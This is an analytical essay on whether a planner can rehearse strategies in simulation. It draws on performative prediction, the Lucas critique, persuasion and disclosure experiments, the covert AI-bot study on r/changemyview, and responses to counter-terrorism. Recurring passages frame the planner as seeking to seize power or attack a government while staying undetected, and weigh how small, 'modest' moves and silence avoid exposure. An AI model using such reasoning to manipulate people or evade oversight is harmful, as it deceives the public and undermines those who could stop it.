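PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, although finding it may take far too long. A typical one is like following a path through a maze from a known entrance. The path must end, but it may have more steps than any computer could take. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would also solve every other problem in the class quickly. One of these is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Researchers have looked for a fast general method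 for decades, and most doubt that one exists.

The problem becomes hard abruptly as ρ rises past 1. If the planner will accept an error of ε, efficient methods still work when ρ exceeds 1 by a small enough multiple of ε, but the problem is hard at a somewhat larger multiple, even with a quadratic loss and a linear reaction. Anagnostides and colleagues also show that any method that learns about the reaction only by retraining can need exponentially many rounds, a result that doesn't depend on assumptions about PPAD.

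The difficulty comes from having many quantities that affect one another. The second electorate has a ρ of 1.5, but its fixed point is easy to find because its forecast is a single number. A fixed point might be hard to find for a strategy with thousands of adjustable parts, even if the planner's simulation contained everybody's true reactions, because the obstacle is calculation rather than missing information. But this hardness result is for the worst case, which real societies may seldom resemble, and a planner can often accept less than a stable point.

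### Choosing at random

If no single forecast would be correct, a forecaster can randomise and aim to be right on average instead. This is the case for the candidate whose supporters stay at home after a favourable forecast. Suppose the newspaper forecasts exactly 50% with a probability of 40%, and very slightly more than 50% otherwise. The candidate gets 53% of the vote in the first case and 48% in the second, which averages out at 50%. Each forecast is wrong, by three points or by two, but the forecast is right on average, and no other single number would have matched the results better.

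*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always find forecasts of this kind efficiently, however abruptly people react, as long as results stay within fixed limits and the forecasts affect only the results. But these forecasts can be useless. In Perdomo's example, an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less likely if it is higher. Mixing forecasts of 50% and slightly over 50% is right on average, but the squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. A forecast of 0% is slightly wrong, since the event then happens 1% of the time, but its squared error is only 0.01.

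Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, extend the result to models that change any part of the data. They use "no-regret" algorithms, which over many rounds do almost as well as the best single choice would have done on the same data. A planner who runs one of these and picks at random among all the models it produced gets a stable mixture, whatever the reaction. This avoids the PPAD problem because no single model has to be stable by itself.

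This approach required many trials. For a typical loss function, the remaining error shrinks like 1/√*T* after *T* rounds, so reaching an error of 1% takes on the order of 10,000 rounds. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo reduce this to about *d* × log(1/ε) rounds, where *d* is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and ε is the remaining error. With 20 adjustable numbers and an error of 1%, that is roughly 20 × 4.6, or 92 rounds, leaving out constant and smaller factors. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when high accuracy is needed. If ρ is at most 1, the planner can average the mixture into a single stable model.

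A stable mixture may be bad for the planner. It serves the newspaper's aim of being right, but the candidate wants to win and loses 60% of the time under it. A campaign that could choose the forecast would always announce 50% or less. The forecast would be wrong by at least three points, but the candidate would win every time, as long as people kept believing the forecasts.

### What the simulation would have to supply

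Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performance of a new model into two parts. The same split works for a strategy if "risk" measures how badly the strategy fails. If *s*₀ is the old strategy and *s* the new one, then

Risk(*s*, *D*(*s*)) = Risk(*s*, *D*(*s*₀)) + [Risk(*s*, *D*(*s*)) − Risk(*s*, *D*(*s*₀))]

The term before the bracket is the new strategy's result if people keep behaving as they did under the old one. A planner can estimate it by testing the strategy on a simulated society calibrated to past behaviour. The bracket is the difference made by people's reaction to the new strategy, and it is zero only if they don't react.

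Methods from performative prediction estimate the bracket by using the new strategy on real people and recording what they do. In the theory, every correction is a real deployment, which could warn an opponent. Farina and Perdomo point out that a large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Ninety-two trials might therefore take the platform several years, and a planner who intends to seize power may get only one trial.

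A planner could run the trials inside the simulation instead, where they cost almost nothing. The theorems would then guarantee a strategy that is stable in the simulated society. Its stability in the real society depends on whether the simulated people change their behaviour as real people would, which the theorems don't address. So I think these results answer the objection that allowing for the reaction leads to an endless regress, but not the objection about past data.

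Real data from a stable strategy can also be misleading. Every alternative looks worse on the data that the current strategy has produced, so the planner never sees a reason to change. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. Lucas also warned against judging alternatives by such data.

The basic theory assumes that society has no memory, so using the same model again always produces the same data. That may be roughly true of loan applicants from one month to the next, but it poorly describes a government that has just uncovered a plot. Farina and Perdomo allow the reaction to depend on everything the planner has done before, but their guarantee is weaker. It compares the planner's choices with a single fixed choice on the data that actually arrived, not on the data that the fixed choice would have produced. It also covers only the average over many rounds, which doesn't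 help a planner whose first mistake is fatal.

### When the opponent is forecasting too

Voters react to a forecast, but a rival campaign may try to predict the planner's next move. Suppose two campaigns must each choose a region for their final rally. The table shows the votes that the planner's campaign takes from the rival.

| | Rival goes north | Rival goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign goes north | 0 | 4,000 |
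| Campaign goes south | 2,000 | 0 |

The rival has always gone north, so a simulation based on its past behaviour predicts that the campaign will gain 2,000 votes by going south. If the rival guesses this plan, it will go south as well, and the campaign will gain nothing. A campaign that expects this should go north, but if the rival anticipates that move, it will go north too, which makes south the better choice again. A more powerful simulation can follow this cycle for more steps, but it will not reach an answer.

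The campaign can end the regress by randomising. If it goes north with a probability of one third and south with a probability of two thirds, it gains an average of ⅔ × 2,000 = 1,333 votes when the rival goes north, and ⅓ × 4,000 = 1,333 when the rival goes south. This is a minimax strategy, one that makes the worst case as good as possible, and it needs no forecast of the rival. The average is lower than the 2,000 votes in the rehearsal, but the rival can't reduce it, even if it knows the probabilities, unless it learns which region the campaign has drawn.

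The floor holds whatever the rival wants. When the two sides' interests are strictly opposed, it is also the most that the campaign can count on against a competent rival. In other contests, a planner may do better with a Stackelberg strategy, which means choosing an action with the other side's response in mind and committing to it first. A government does this when it announces a tax credit after working out how firms will respond. Anagnostides and colleagues note that optimal models in performative prediction correspond to Stackelberg strategies, and stable ones to Nash equilibria. But a planner can pick the best commitment only by predicting the response, so this strategy again requires a forecast.

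Minimax doesn't need that forecast, but its guarantee covers only the moves and payoffs in the table, so it fails if the rival can do something else, such as getting the rallies cancelled. The guarantee is also an average, and someone who can try only once can do worse. The guaranteed payoff may also be low. For a planner plotting against a government that could destroy it, doing nothing may have the best worst case.

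## How far behaviour shifted when economic policy changed

Lucas calculated that the effect of an investment tax credit might be four to seven times the standard estimate. He assumed what firms expect, so his figures don't measure how far behaviour shifts when a policy changes. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, checked every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence of such shifts. *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), a statistical review of the published tests, reports that the support disappears after one discounts models with questionable specifications.

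Most economists still believed the critique anyway. They may have been right to, because the usual tests are bad at detecting the effect even in artificial economies where it is known to exist.

### Oil, food and the 1970s

Keynesian models of the late 1960s implied that the United States could keep unemployment at 4% if it accepted 4% inflation, and the 1970s looked like a national test of them. By early 1975, inflation had reached 12% and unemployment was 9%. In 1979 Lucas and Thomas Sargent called this "econometric failure on a grand scale".

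The Keynesians replied that their models' errors came from an oil crisis, not from a mistake about how people respond to policy. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) describes several versions of this defence. Lawrence Klein simulated an ordinary change in taxes or spending in the Wharton model, one of the large models of the time, and got the usual trade-off between inflation and unemployment. When he simulated a jump in food or fuel prices instead, both rose, as they had in reality. Otto Eckstein used another large model to rank six causes of the crisis. Energy came first, food prices second and monetary policy third, and he concluded that changes of policy regime had been a minor source of forecasting errors.

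Eckstein's ranking comes from the kind of model that was in dispute, so it may understate how much behaviour had changed. Alan Blinder tested for a change more directly. Lucas's explanation implied a shift in the coefficients that link inflation to its own past, and Blinder found none. He also pointed out that the Phillips curve fitted well again once economists added oil prices, although the right variable is easier to identify after a failure. Stanley Fischer accepted Lucas's logic but complained that nobody had shown that it mattered in practice.

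### Did the equations break?

The standard way to look for the effect is the Chow test. Researchers pick the date of a policy change, fit an equation separately to the data before and after it, and compare the errors with those of a single equation for the whole period. If two equations fit much better than one, behaviour has probably changed. A related method, which Carlo Favero and David Hendry reviewed in 1992, is to confirm that the policy rule changed and then check whether people's behaviour changed with it. If the rule changed but behaviour didn't, the critique seems not to apply. Ericsson and Irons came to that conclusion about the amount of money people in Britain choose to hold.

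The best-known case is the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Before 1980 it raised its interest rate by about 0.8 percentage points for each extra point of inflation, so borrowing became cheaper in real terms as inflation rose. It became much stricter about inflation under Paul Volcker, who became chairman in 1979, and by the 1990s it was raising the rate by about 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation.

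Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, tested backward-looking and forward-looking models on American data from 1966 to 1997. Backward-looking models, the type Lucas criticized, make inflation and output depend on their own past. Forward-looking models assume, as Lucas recommended, that people plan ahead with rational expectations. For a break in late 1979, the backward-looking model had a p-value of 0.35, which means chance alone would produce an apparent break at least that large about a third of the time. The simplest forward-looking model had a p-value of about one in a hundred trillion. A version with more persistent shocks did better, but its p-value was only 0.0015.

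So the models designed to survive a change of policy were the ones that broke. They had also fitted the data badly before the break, when the simple forward-looking model tended to predict high inflation while actual inflation was low. Estrella and Fuhrer's point is that a model can get people's aims or expectations wrong, and will then be unstable however good its theory sounds. They don't conclude that economists should give up on modelling motives.

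Estrella and Fuhrer found moderate evidence of a break in the backward-looking model in 1983 when they estimated the break date from the data. When they included the central bank's policy rule in the test, no model was stable.

### Shifts that tests can miss

To check the test that Favero and Hendry reviewed, Lindé ran it on an artificial economy in which the critique was known to matter (*Testing for the Lucas Critique*, 2001). According to Mollick's encyclopedia entry *Lucas Critique*, Lindé changed the monetary policy rule without warning halfway through the simulated data. With samples of realistic length, the test usually failed to detect that behaviour had changed.

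Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, objected that Lindé's economy didn't move much like a real one. He built model economies from estimates for the United States and gave their inhabitants rational expectations. For each combination of economy and rules, he ran 5,000 simulations, each with 30 years under an old Federal Reserve rule followed by 30 under a new one. Using a Chow test with a 5% false-alarm rate, he found a break in a median of only 6% of runs across the combinations, and in no more than 16% for any of them.

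Rudebusch then asked whether the breaks were small or just hard to detect. He concluded that they were small, because the average coefficients hardly differed between rules. How small they appear depends somewhat on the horizon. In one of his economies, the coefficients on past inflation add up to 0.90 under the old rule and 0.73 under the new one. If output stays fixed, the total inflation that follows a one-off shock is ten times the shock under the old rule, or 1/(1 − 0.90), and less than four times under the new one, or 1/(1 − 0.73). In the full model, where output and interest rates also respond, Rudebusch found only small differences.

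His method couldn't handle a central bank too lax to control inflation, so he raised two of his three estimates of the old rule from about 0.8 to 1.1. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, kept the old rule lax. In their artificial economy, inflation can then rise partly because people expect it to. Switching to a strict rule, with nothing else changed, cut typical swings in inflation by 67% and in output by 42%.

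This calming of the economy makes the break hard to detect with a Chow test, which assumes that the random errors are equally large before and after. Lubik and Surico's standard test detected the change in the inflation equation only 9% of the time, but allowing for the difference in errors raised the detection rate to 45%. In real American data from 1960 to 2005, the standard test found no break in the equations for inflation or output. The corrected test found a break in both, and they dated these breaks to 1981 and 1983.

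This is probably the best evidence that Lucas was right about a large change of regime. It isn't conclusive, because other things also changed in the early 1980s. The size of the policy change matters too. When Lubik and Surico simulated a central bank that was already strict and became stricter, even the corrected test detected the shift in inflation only 23% of the time.

Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, is more sceptical of Lucas. He argues that forecasts fail mainly when averages shift, and that sensible people who can't know how the economy works will use simple forecasting rules that still work when policy changes. But he also shows why good forecasts shouldn't reassure a planner much.

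Suppose a quantity fluctuates around zero, and its value each quarter is −0.2 times the previous one plus a random shock with a standard deviation of 1. Then behaviour changes, and the −0.2 becomes +0.2. If a forecaster keeps using −0.2, the typical error grows from 1 to about 1.08, which is easy to overlook. But a push above zero, which used to leave the next quarter's value slightly below zero on average, now leaves it slightly above. Hendry simulated a larger version with two quantities, in which three of the four coefficients changed sign halfway through 120 periods. Tests detected the change in fewer than a quarter of 1,000 runs, although most of the responses to a push had reversed. A planner could check a simulation against years of records, find no loss of accuracy, and still be wrong about the direction of an important reaction.

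### Moves that people already expect

Christopher Sims thought Lucas had chosen an unusual case. Lucas compared rules that people believe will last forever, even though governments keep changing them. According to Rudebusch, Sims argued in 1982 that people instead assign some probability to each possible rule. An apparent change of regime may then be a switch to another rule they already thought possible.

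Voters who have lived through many elections know that campaigns turn nasty when the race is close. If a campaign starts attacking its rival in October, the voters' idea of how campaigns behave does not change, so records of past elections remain a fair guide to their response. *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, by Grossman, credits Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon with showing that Lucas and Sargent's own way of evaluating policy is also vulnerable to the Lucas critique.

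Sims's argument holds only if people have thought of the new conduct beforehand. A planner therefore needs a way to tell an ordinary move from one that will make people revise their beliefs. Leeper and Zha (2003) offer one for monetary policy in *Modest Policy Interventions*. They call an intervention modest if it doesn't significantly change what people believe about the regime. To judge this, they compare the intervention's direct effect with the usual effects of the central bank's past surprises. If the new effect would be improbably large by that standard, people are likely to suspect that the rules have changed.

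A simplified version works like a standard score. Suppose that the bank's interest rate usually differs from what people expected by about 0.25 points, upwards or downwards at random, and that every surprise has the same effect. Over *n* quarters, random surprises add up to a total with a standard deviation of 0.25 × √*n*. The score is

*z* = total surprise / (0.25 × √*n*)

Now suppose that the bank sets its rate 0.25 points higher than expected every quarter.

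| Quarters | Total surprise | *z* | Chance of a total this far from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 32% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2 | 5% |
| 8 | 2.00 | 2.8 | 0.5% |

The bank's first move is unremarkable, but after two years of identical moves, anyone following them would conclude that its policy had changed. A planner who hopes to stay within the old regime therefore has to monitor the total change as well as the size of each move.

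Leeper and Zha found that many of the interventions the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest, and that a linear model fitted to past data can reliably forecast their effects. This favours rehearsal, because a planner limited to modest interventions could still noticeably change the course of the economy.

### Building a new rule out of old surprises

*What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (McKay and Wolf, 2023) goes further and shows how to predict the effects of a rule that nobody has tried. The method requires knowing how the economy has responded to two kinds of departure from the existing rule, surprises that take effect at once and news about future policy, but it doesn't require a full account of people's preferences.

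Suppose an oil shock would add 4 points to inflation this year and 2 points next year if the central bank left its interest rate alone, as its present rule requires. The bank is considering a rule that raises the rate by half a point for each extra point of inflation. Past data show that a surprise one-point increase in the rate lowers inflation by 0.5 points in both years. News that next year's rate will be one point higher lowers inflation by 0.2 points this year and 0.6 points next year.

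Let *a* be the increase this year and *b* the increase next year, which the bank announces now. The new rule requires

*a* = ½ × (4 − 0.5*a* − 0.2*b*)

*b* = ½ × (2 − 0.5*a* − 0.6*b*)

The solution is an increase of about 1.6 points this year and 0.5 points next year. The oil shock then adds about 3.1 points to inflation this year and 0.9 points next year.

The calculation avoids the Lucas critique because the data already include a response to changed expectations. Households and firms base their decisions on the interest rates they face and expect. If past policy surprises and announcements can reproduce the rates that the new rule would bring, people should behave as they would under that rule.

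The method requires a lot of data, because a realistic policy lasts for many years and economists in principle need to know how people respond to news about policy in each of them. Usually they have evidence on only a few such announcements, and McKay and Wolf discuss what to do in that case. The method also assumes that effects add up and grow in proportion to the size of the policy change, which rules out panics and tipping points. Finally, it assumes that people care only about the path of policy, not the rule or motive behind it. That is reasonable for a mortgage rate but much less so for the campaign that secretly pays local figures to praise its candidate, because voters who find out will care who paid and why.

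### Beyond the range of the data

A campaign that has worked the same district for years has a record a little like a central bank's, so it can check whether a heavier week of advertising is a modest change compared with what it has done before. Old records may remain a good guide across a fairly wide range of changes, since Rudebusch's equations changed little when the Federal Reserve's rule changed substantially.

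But the size of an act is a poor measure of how much it surprises people. Paying one baker would be a tiny part of a campaign's spending, yet it could change what voters think of the whole campaign if they heard about it. To apply Leeper and Zha's test, the planner would have to measure what the act reveals, and records of past spending don't contain that.

The households and firms in these studies were also not trying to defeat the central bank. Even for them, Estrella and Fuhrer warn that stability across past policy changes doesn't ensure stability across future ones, and Rudebusch makes the same reservation about rules outside historical experience. An untried kind of attack is even further outside that experience. There is no normal variation to compare it with, so the score has no denominator. McKay and Wolf's method would need a record of how the target responded to smaller surprises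 of the same sort, and a planner could create one only by making small attacks on a government that it wants to catch unprepared.

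## What people do when they learn someone is manipulating them

The case against rehearsal assumes that voters will behave differently once they discover that a campaign secretly paid their baker to praise its candidate. Psychologists have tested parts of this assumption since the early 1960s, and their results support a moderate version of it.

The praise may persuade the voters less. They may avoid or punish the campaign, for example by shutting the door on its volunteers. They may also begin to doubt everyone who praises a candidate, including people who weren't paid to do it.

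Most experiments measure only the first reaction. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), who compared the cost of persuading voters with chatbots and with ordinary campaigning, separate two steps that they take from the political scientist John Zaller. People have to receive a message before they can accept it, so roughly

total influence = share of people who receive the message × average change among them

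Suppose a message reaches 60% of voters and shifts those it reaches by 10 points, an average of 6 points across all voters. If its purpose becomes known, it might reach only 30% of voters and shift them by only 5 points, an average of 1.5. An experiment that paid everyone to read the message would miss the drop in audience, so it would show the message losing half its influence instead of three quarters.

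### Why people might resist

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance. According to the theory, people value their freedom to choose their own opinions, and an obvious attempt to change an opinion threatens that freedom. They restore it by rejecting the message, whatever it is about.

Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's persuasion knowledge model, from 1994, relies more on learning. Over their lives, people learn the common tactics of persuasion and form ideas about what persuaders want. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes this knowledge as a kind of literacy. Once people recognise a tactic, its meaning changes, so they now take the baker's kind words as an advertisement rather than a neighbour's opinion. In the model, people can still recognise an attempt at persuasion, decide that the argument is good and accept it.

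### Warnings before a message

In a typical forewarning experiment, researchers tell only one of two groups that it is about to receive a message against its views, then give both groups the message. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, combined 17 such studies and found that the warned groups ended up 0.38 standard deviations further from the message's position. If opinions follow a bell curve, about 65% of warned people were less persuaded than the average unwarned person.

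The message still had some effect on people who had been warned. In seven studies with a control group that received neither a warning nor a message, the warned group was 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message's position than the control group was.

The average effect combines very different results for topics that mattered to the participants and topics that didn't. Six studies compared the two, mostly by telling students that a new university policy, such as replacing professors with teaching assistants, would start either soon or years later. The warning reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations when the topic mattered and by 0.01 when it didn't. The first figure is imprecise. Two studies, with only 10 and 20 students in each group, found reductions of 2.3 and 2.7, while the other four found reductions of 0.17 to 1.32.

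Even so, a difference of this kind could mislead a planner whose rehearsal predicts average persuasion quite well. Suppose that a message about the local hospital moves unsuspecting voters by 1 standard deviation and a message about a distant trade treaty moves them by 0.5, so the planner chooses the hospital message. If voters are on their guard and the two averages apply, the hospital message moves them by only 0.08 and the treaty message by 0.49, which makes the treaty message the better choice.

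Wood and Quinn also found that warnings that mentioned only an intention to persuade had about the same effect as warnings that gave only the topic and the position (0.45 and 0.42). This fits poorly with reactance theory, since announcing the intention should threaten people's freedom more. In three studies that kept people busy with another task between the warning and the message, the warning had no detectable effect. Resistance seems to come mainly from thinking up counterarguments, which takes attention and some reason to care.

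When researchers asked for opinions after the warning but before the message, the result reversed. In 20 studies, warned people moved 0.37 standard deviations towards the position they were about to hear. Wood and Quinn think that people who expect to be won over would rather agree in advance than feel gullible later. The shift largely disappeared if the researchers cancelled the message. A pollster who questioned voters between the warning and the message would conclude that the warning had helped the campaign.

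These experiments only partly resemble discovering a real manipulation. The warning came from a researcher, at most 15 minutes before the message, and Wood and Quinn excluded studies where it came afterwards. Voters usually learn that praise was secretly paid for after they have heard it.

### Knowing the source and knowing the aim

There is more evidence from advertising, because many countries require media to disclose sponsored content. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers on disclosures such as the tag "#spon" or a notice about product placement. Disclosure correlated at about 0.26 with recognising the advertising and understanding its purpose. It correlated at only 0.11 with resistance, −0.11 with attitude to the brand and −0.13 with credibility. Its correlation with what people said they would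 buy or do was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

People therefore noticed much more than they changed. With groups of equal size, a correlation of −0.11 corresponds to about 0.22 standard deviations, a little over half the forewarning effect. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), another meta-analysis, also reports that people who see through a marketing tactic usually judge the marketer less favourably, though results vary considerably.

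Eisend and colleagues examined how disclosure lowers people's opinions of a brand. Understanding that an advertisement was meant to persuade had a significant effect on those opinions, but recognising that it was an advertisement did not.

The same distinction helps explain some puzzling results about AI. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. On average, the messages moved support by 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, and the margin of error rules out a loss of more than about two points. Nearly everyone who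 saw a label believed it. The one exception was older participants, who reacted somewhat worse to the AI label than to the human one.

The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) covers other labelling experiments in which people rated an AI source as less competent, or rated arguments as less persuasive when the label said AI had written them. The findings may disagree partly because researchers ask different questions, since a reader can give an argument a low rating because a machine wrote it and still change their mind.

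Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested both kinds of information in one experiment. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults chatted with a persuasive bot about one of 60 policies. One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a prominent label marking the content as AI-generated. A third saw the same label and the bot's actual instructions, which were to argue for the policy with facts and evidence while hiding its aim to persuade.

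| What participants saw | Average change in support, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the bot's instructions | 6.3 |

At least 98% of each group knew they were talking to an AI chatbot, so the label gave them almost no new information. Seeing the instructions halved the effect. People who saw them argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier, which again fits counterarguing better than reactance. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, while the AI label alone had no such effect.

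These experiments count against a strong form of the reflexivity objection, in which whatever a planner learned from unsuspecting people becomes worthless once they notice. A planner who tested the chatbot on people unaware of its instructions would have expected an effect of about 12.6 points and got 6.3. The prediction would have had the right direction but a serious error in size, a factor of two, compared with four or more for the standard estimate in Lucas's tax credit example. The planner could have ignored people's reaction to the AI label altogether.

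But the experimental conditions favored the planner. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, and Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people had firm views. The researchers told participants about the source or the aim at the start, and none of the participants discovered that somebody they trusted had deceived them for months. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also made everybody complete two rounds of conversation, so they couldn't measure how many people would have refused to talk to the bot.

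### Four months on r/changemyview

One field case, on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, includes a deception, its discovery and what people did next. The forum has almost four million members, who post opinions and invite others to argue against them. A member who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta", so there is a public record of which replies persuaded someone.

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted replies written by AI. Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a small rehearsal before each reply. Language models wrote 16 possible replies to a post, another model judged them in a knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes. For some posts, a model first guessed the member's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and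 comments. For others, the replies came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

The personalised replies won a delta 18% of the time and the generic ones 17%, compared with 9% for replies from the model trained on past winners and 3% for replies by ordinary members. These rates cover 478 posts, after the researchers excluded those that were later deleted. In total, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder. According to the draft, no member ever raised the suspicion that AI had written the comments.

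The researchers had always planned to reveal the experiment when it ended. They sent the moderators a description and apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. On 26 April 2025 the moderators told the members about the experiment. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the members learned that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Members wrote about 1,500 comments in response, many of them about trust.

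The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. They told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first, but that actively manipulating members was "a line we cannot accept being crossed". Reddit removed the accounts and their comments. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and promised "formal legal demands".

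At first the university largely stood by the project. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but replied that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. But within days it announced an investigation and said that the researchers had decided not to publish. Its ethics committee, which had told the researchers beforehand that the study would be "exceptionally challenging", planned a stricter review process, according to Futurism's *Reddit Drama Escalates*. The researchers apologised again and said they had permanently stopped using the data, Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports. In early May, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the site would use outside services to check that some users were human (Gülen, 2025, *Reddit says AI bots are too good now some users must verify*).

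The researchers had measured deltas, which record whether one person changed their mind about one opinion. The moderators, lawyers and university officials who did most to stop the project instead acted against the accounts, the data and the researchers, and Reddit then changed how it checks its users. Four months of deltas contained no information about any of this. A simulation calibrated on them might have predicted the next month's deltas very well, as long as the experiment stayed secret.

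The comments kept persuading people throughout the experiment, but the team lost the publication it had worked for. Zhong et al. (2025) describe a milder version of this experience on Reddit in *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions*. Climate change deniers engaged more positively with the researchers' bot when it linked to peer-reviewed evidence, but the project also met hostile responses from the community and account bans.

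A secretive planner could also take some encouragement from the Zurich case. Nobody detected the accounts in four months, and the members found out only because the researchers came forward. The researchers also worked for a university with an ethics committee and a reputation to protect. An anonymous operator who stayed silent would have had less to lose, perhaps only the accounts.

### Doubting everyone else

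Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members of r/changemyview would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. One Retraction Watch reader wrote that if AI posters became common, they would stop letting anything they read online change their mind. But another thought that if the words had an effect, it shouldn't matter who had written them.

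Wider suspicion could hurt a planner more than one failed message. Suppose that ten local figures praise a candidate, that each adds 0.2 points to the vote, and that the campaign has paid only one of them, a baker. If voters find out and discount only the baker, the candidate loses 0.2 points. If they also trust the nine unpaid figures half as much, the candidate loses another 0.9. A rehearsal that tested only the baker's message would miss most of the damage.

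None of the studies above measured this effect.

| Evidence | Weaker persuasion | Avoiding or punishing the sender | Suspicion of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forewarning experiments | Yes | No | No |
| Sponsorship disclosures | Yes, as attitude to the brand | Partly, through ratings and stated intentions | No |
| AI labels in Gallegos and colleagues | Yes | Partly, through willingness to share the message | No |
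| Instructions in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Yes | Punishment, through support for penalties, but not avoidance | No |
| Deltas on r/changemyview | No, because counting ended before the disclosure | No | No |
| Response to the disclosure on Reddit | No | Yes, as events without a measured rate | Only as individual comments |

To measure whether exposing one manipulator makes people distrust other senders, researchers would have to expose one sender and then test how people respond to an honest message from somebody else. This test could still miss suspicion that spreads through the news, because the news also reaches the comparison group. If a scandal cuts the effect of every message from 12 points to 8, people who see the experiment's warning and people who don't will both move by 8, and researchers will find no difference.

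Repeating an experiment years later would help show whether reactions change. The two large meta-analyses suggest that they do, though in opposite directions. Wood and Quinn found that warnings produced more resistance in later studies. In Eisend and colleagues' data, disclosures harmed opinions of a brand less in later years, perhaps because people had got used to them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr likewise expect that the effect of disclosing a chatbot's instructions may fade with repetition. A planner could add a measured penalty for exposure to a simulation, but would have to keep updating it.

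## How governments and other opponents respond to attack

A voter who feels manipulated can ignore a message or shut the door. Governments and armed groups can do much more, and some of them want the planner to fail. Researchers have rarely measured how such opponents respond. *The Billion Dollar Question* (Chicago Policy Review, 2016) reports that the Campbell systematic review of counter-terrorism policy started with over 20,000 documents and found only seven studies that met its minimum standard.

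### Metal detectors in airports

In 1973 American airports installed metal detectors to stop hijackers. Here the government is the planner and the hijackers are its opponents. The economist William Landes found in 1978 that hijackings had become far rarer, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked at what attackers did instead. They took quarterly data on international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988, sorted by type, and fitted equations in which each type depends on the recent numbers of every type. With only hijackings (*h*) and kidnappings (*k*), the first equation would look like this:

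*h*ₜ = *a* + *b* × *h*ₜ₋₁ + *c* × *k*ₜ₋₁ + *d* × *M*ₜ + *e*ₜ

*M* is 0 before the metal detectors were introduced and 1 afterwards, so *d* is their immediate effect on hijackings, and *e* is a random shock. A second equation models kidnappings in the same way. If the detectors lower hijackings and raise kidnappings, attackers have probably switched from one to the other.

According to *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, assassinations and sieges with hostages increased. Sandler later concluded that attacking people instead of facilities may have meant fewer incidents but more casualties, according to the US National Science Foundation.

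Both can be true, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the detectors directly prevent six hijackings a quarter, and each hijacking normally inspires 0.4 more in the next. The reduction then grows to 6/(1 − 0.4), or ten a quarter. If attackers instead carry out three more assassinations and kidnappings a quarter, incidents fall by seven overall. But if a hijacking kills one person on average and each of the other attacks kills four, deaths rise by two.

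A theory of motives could have predicted this switch, at least roughly, while records of hijackings alone could not have revealed it. Enders told the university that he and Sandler had expected terrorists to behave like firms, which buy less of whatever becomes more expensive and more of something similar. This supports the view that a simulation of motives can predict a reaction that a simulation of habits would miss. The case was fairly easy, though, because attackers moved to methods they already used. The theory also doesn't predict how many would switch.

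Metal detectors may not explain all of the fall in hijackings, because the United States and Cuba also agreed in February 1973 to punish or return hijackers. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review, says only that attackers "may" switch to other kinds of attack, and reports that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism.

### The fourth plane on 11 September 2001

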